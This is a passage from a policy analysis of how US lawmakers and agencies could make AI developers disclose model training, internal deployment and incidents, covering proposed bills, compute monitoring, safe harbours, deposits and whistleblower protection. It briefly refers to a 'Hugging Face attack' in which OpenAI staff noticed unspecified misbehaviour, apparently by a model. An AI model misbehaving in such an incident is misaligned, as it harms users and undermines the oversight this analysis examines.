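On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a bill to make certain AI companies disclose more. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. A statute would make disclosure more likely to continue, and the threat of enforcement should make companies more careful about accuracy. The commission mainly handles consumer protection and competition, so it would have to pay for technical experts or borrow them. Trump did not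 include the commission in his list of agencies that would deal with misuse.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The disclosures would give the government a more complete picture of internal deployment. Only Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research is done by AI, and officials can't tell whether other developers are ahead of it. Companies would have to collect new data and might reveal their research methods to rivals, though confidential reports would limit that risk. A common way of measuring would matter as much as the requirement itself, since two companies could describe the same work quite differently.

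Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. He argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that wants to steer or slow AI development with high assurance must be able to monitor training itself. Company reports would be enough only for a government willing to accept more risk. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so officials are much more likely to notice it during training than afterwards. Most advanced computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Monitoring them could reveal models that no company had mentioned, which none of the other proposals reliably does, but it would be by far the most intrusive option.

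### Combining a legal minimum with voluntary sharing

Governments can require some disclosures and leave others voluntary. The table shows what the main designs combining the two would improve and what drawbacks they would have.

| Design | Tests it would improve | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Different information for different recipients | Completeness | Secure offices and skilled staff in government |
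| Compulsory minimum, with confidential sharing above it | Timeliness, continuity | Companies may stop at the minimum |
| Safe harbour | Completeness, timeliness | Weaker deterrence; possibly less compensation for victims |
| Outside verification | Accuracy, checkability | Fees, security risks and a shortage of evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection | Completeness, accuracy | Leaked trade secrets; companies may write less down |

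Kolt and colleagues developed the first of these designs, in which only governments receive the details of how a company builds its models. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the scheme is probably close to something a developer could accept. A company could restrict the information further within government, for example by sending evidence of biological capabilities only to biosecurity officials. It could also hide its name from rivals while disclosing it to an agency with good security.

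One of the scheme's two ways to keep companies involved without a law is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it. This gives a company that is behind its rivals a good reason to join, but the leading company may have little to learn from the others.

Companies could also pay a deposit and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. For example, a developer might deposit $80 million and get back $10 million after each of eight quarterly reports. If it left after two reports, it would lose $60 million, but if it left after seven, it would lose only $10 million. The developer would need to renew the deposit to keep the incentive strong, and companies with billions in revenue would need to deposit far more. Someone would also have to decide whether a report with little detail counted as good faith.

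A compulsory minimum would achieve some of this more simply. The law could require companies to report that each large model exists, when they start using it internally and any serious incident, while they voluntarily shared unfinished test results and early worries in confidence. Their voluntary testing agreements could continue alongside these reports. But companies might send nothing beyond the minimum, especially if officials had punished one of them for something it volunteered.

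A safe harbour is meant to prevent that, but a promise from regulators would not remove every legal risk. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack as well as California's lawsuit. A law could stop private plaintiffs from using a company's prompt report as evidence, but that would make victims' cases harder to prove. Limiting the protection to the report itself would be a reasonable compromise, since victims could still rely on the company's logs and other records.

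Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but argued that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since outsiders still don't know when OpenAI's staff first noticed the misbehaviour. If companies had to keep a dated log of each suspected incident, an auditor could compare it with the date of the official report. The log would take little effort to keep, although companies might be slower to call something an incident if their reporting time were counted from that moment.

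All these designs also need a competent recipient. Besides security and technical skill, Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. The federal testing centre falls short on both because it has a small budget and informal ties to the White House. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

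### Whistleblowers as a check on companies

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company had ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails.

Many whistleblower laws protect people only when they report a breach of the law, so an employee who reveals a lawful but dangerous practice may have no protection. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would address part of this problem by making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it was following its own safety framework. Existing protections would then cover an employee who exposed such a lie. But a company with a vague framework could take serious risks without lying, and employees who reported those risks might still have no protection.

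Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a problem. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. If only three know, the chance is 14%. Better legal protection that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise these figures to 88% and 27%. Colleagues influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a company could protect a secret by telling fewer people. Whistleblowers are also an unreliable source of early warnings, because many will first try to solve the problem internally.

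### What the new Congress could do

The November elections made federal legislation more likely. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants much stronger AI rules. If every Democratic senator supported a bill, it would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would be much harder, requiring 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans.

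Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress could attract majorities that large, though he admits the evidence is unclear. Legislators could also add such measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

Congressional committees can meanwhile question company staff under oath without a new law. Wiblin suggests asking what models each developer is training, how much computing power it is using, and whether it has left any safety tests unpublished because the results were embarrassing. Answers to the first two questions would recover some of the information that companies had to report under Executive Order 14110. Witnesses would risk prosecution for lying, which should improve accuracy, and committees could hear commercial secrets in private. But a developer that began training a more dangerous model a month after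 the hearing would have no duty to tell the committee.
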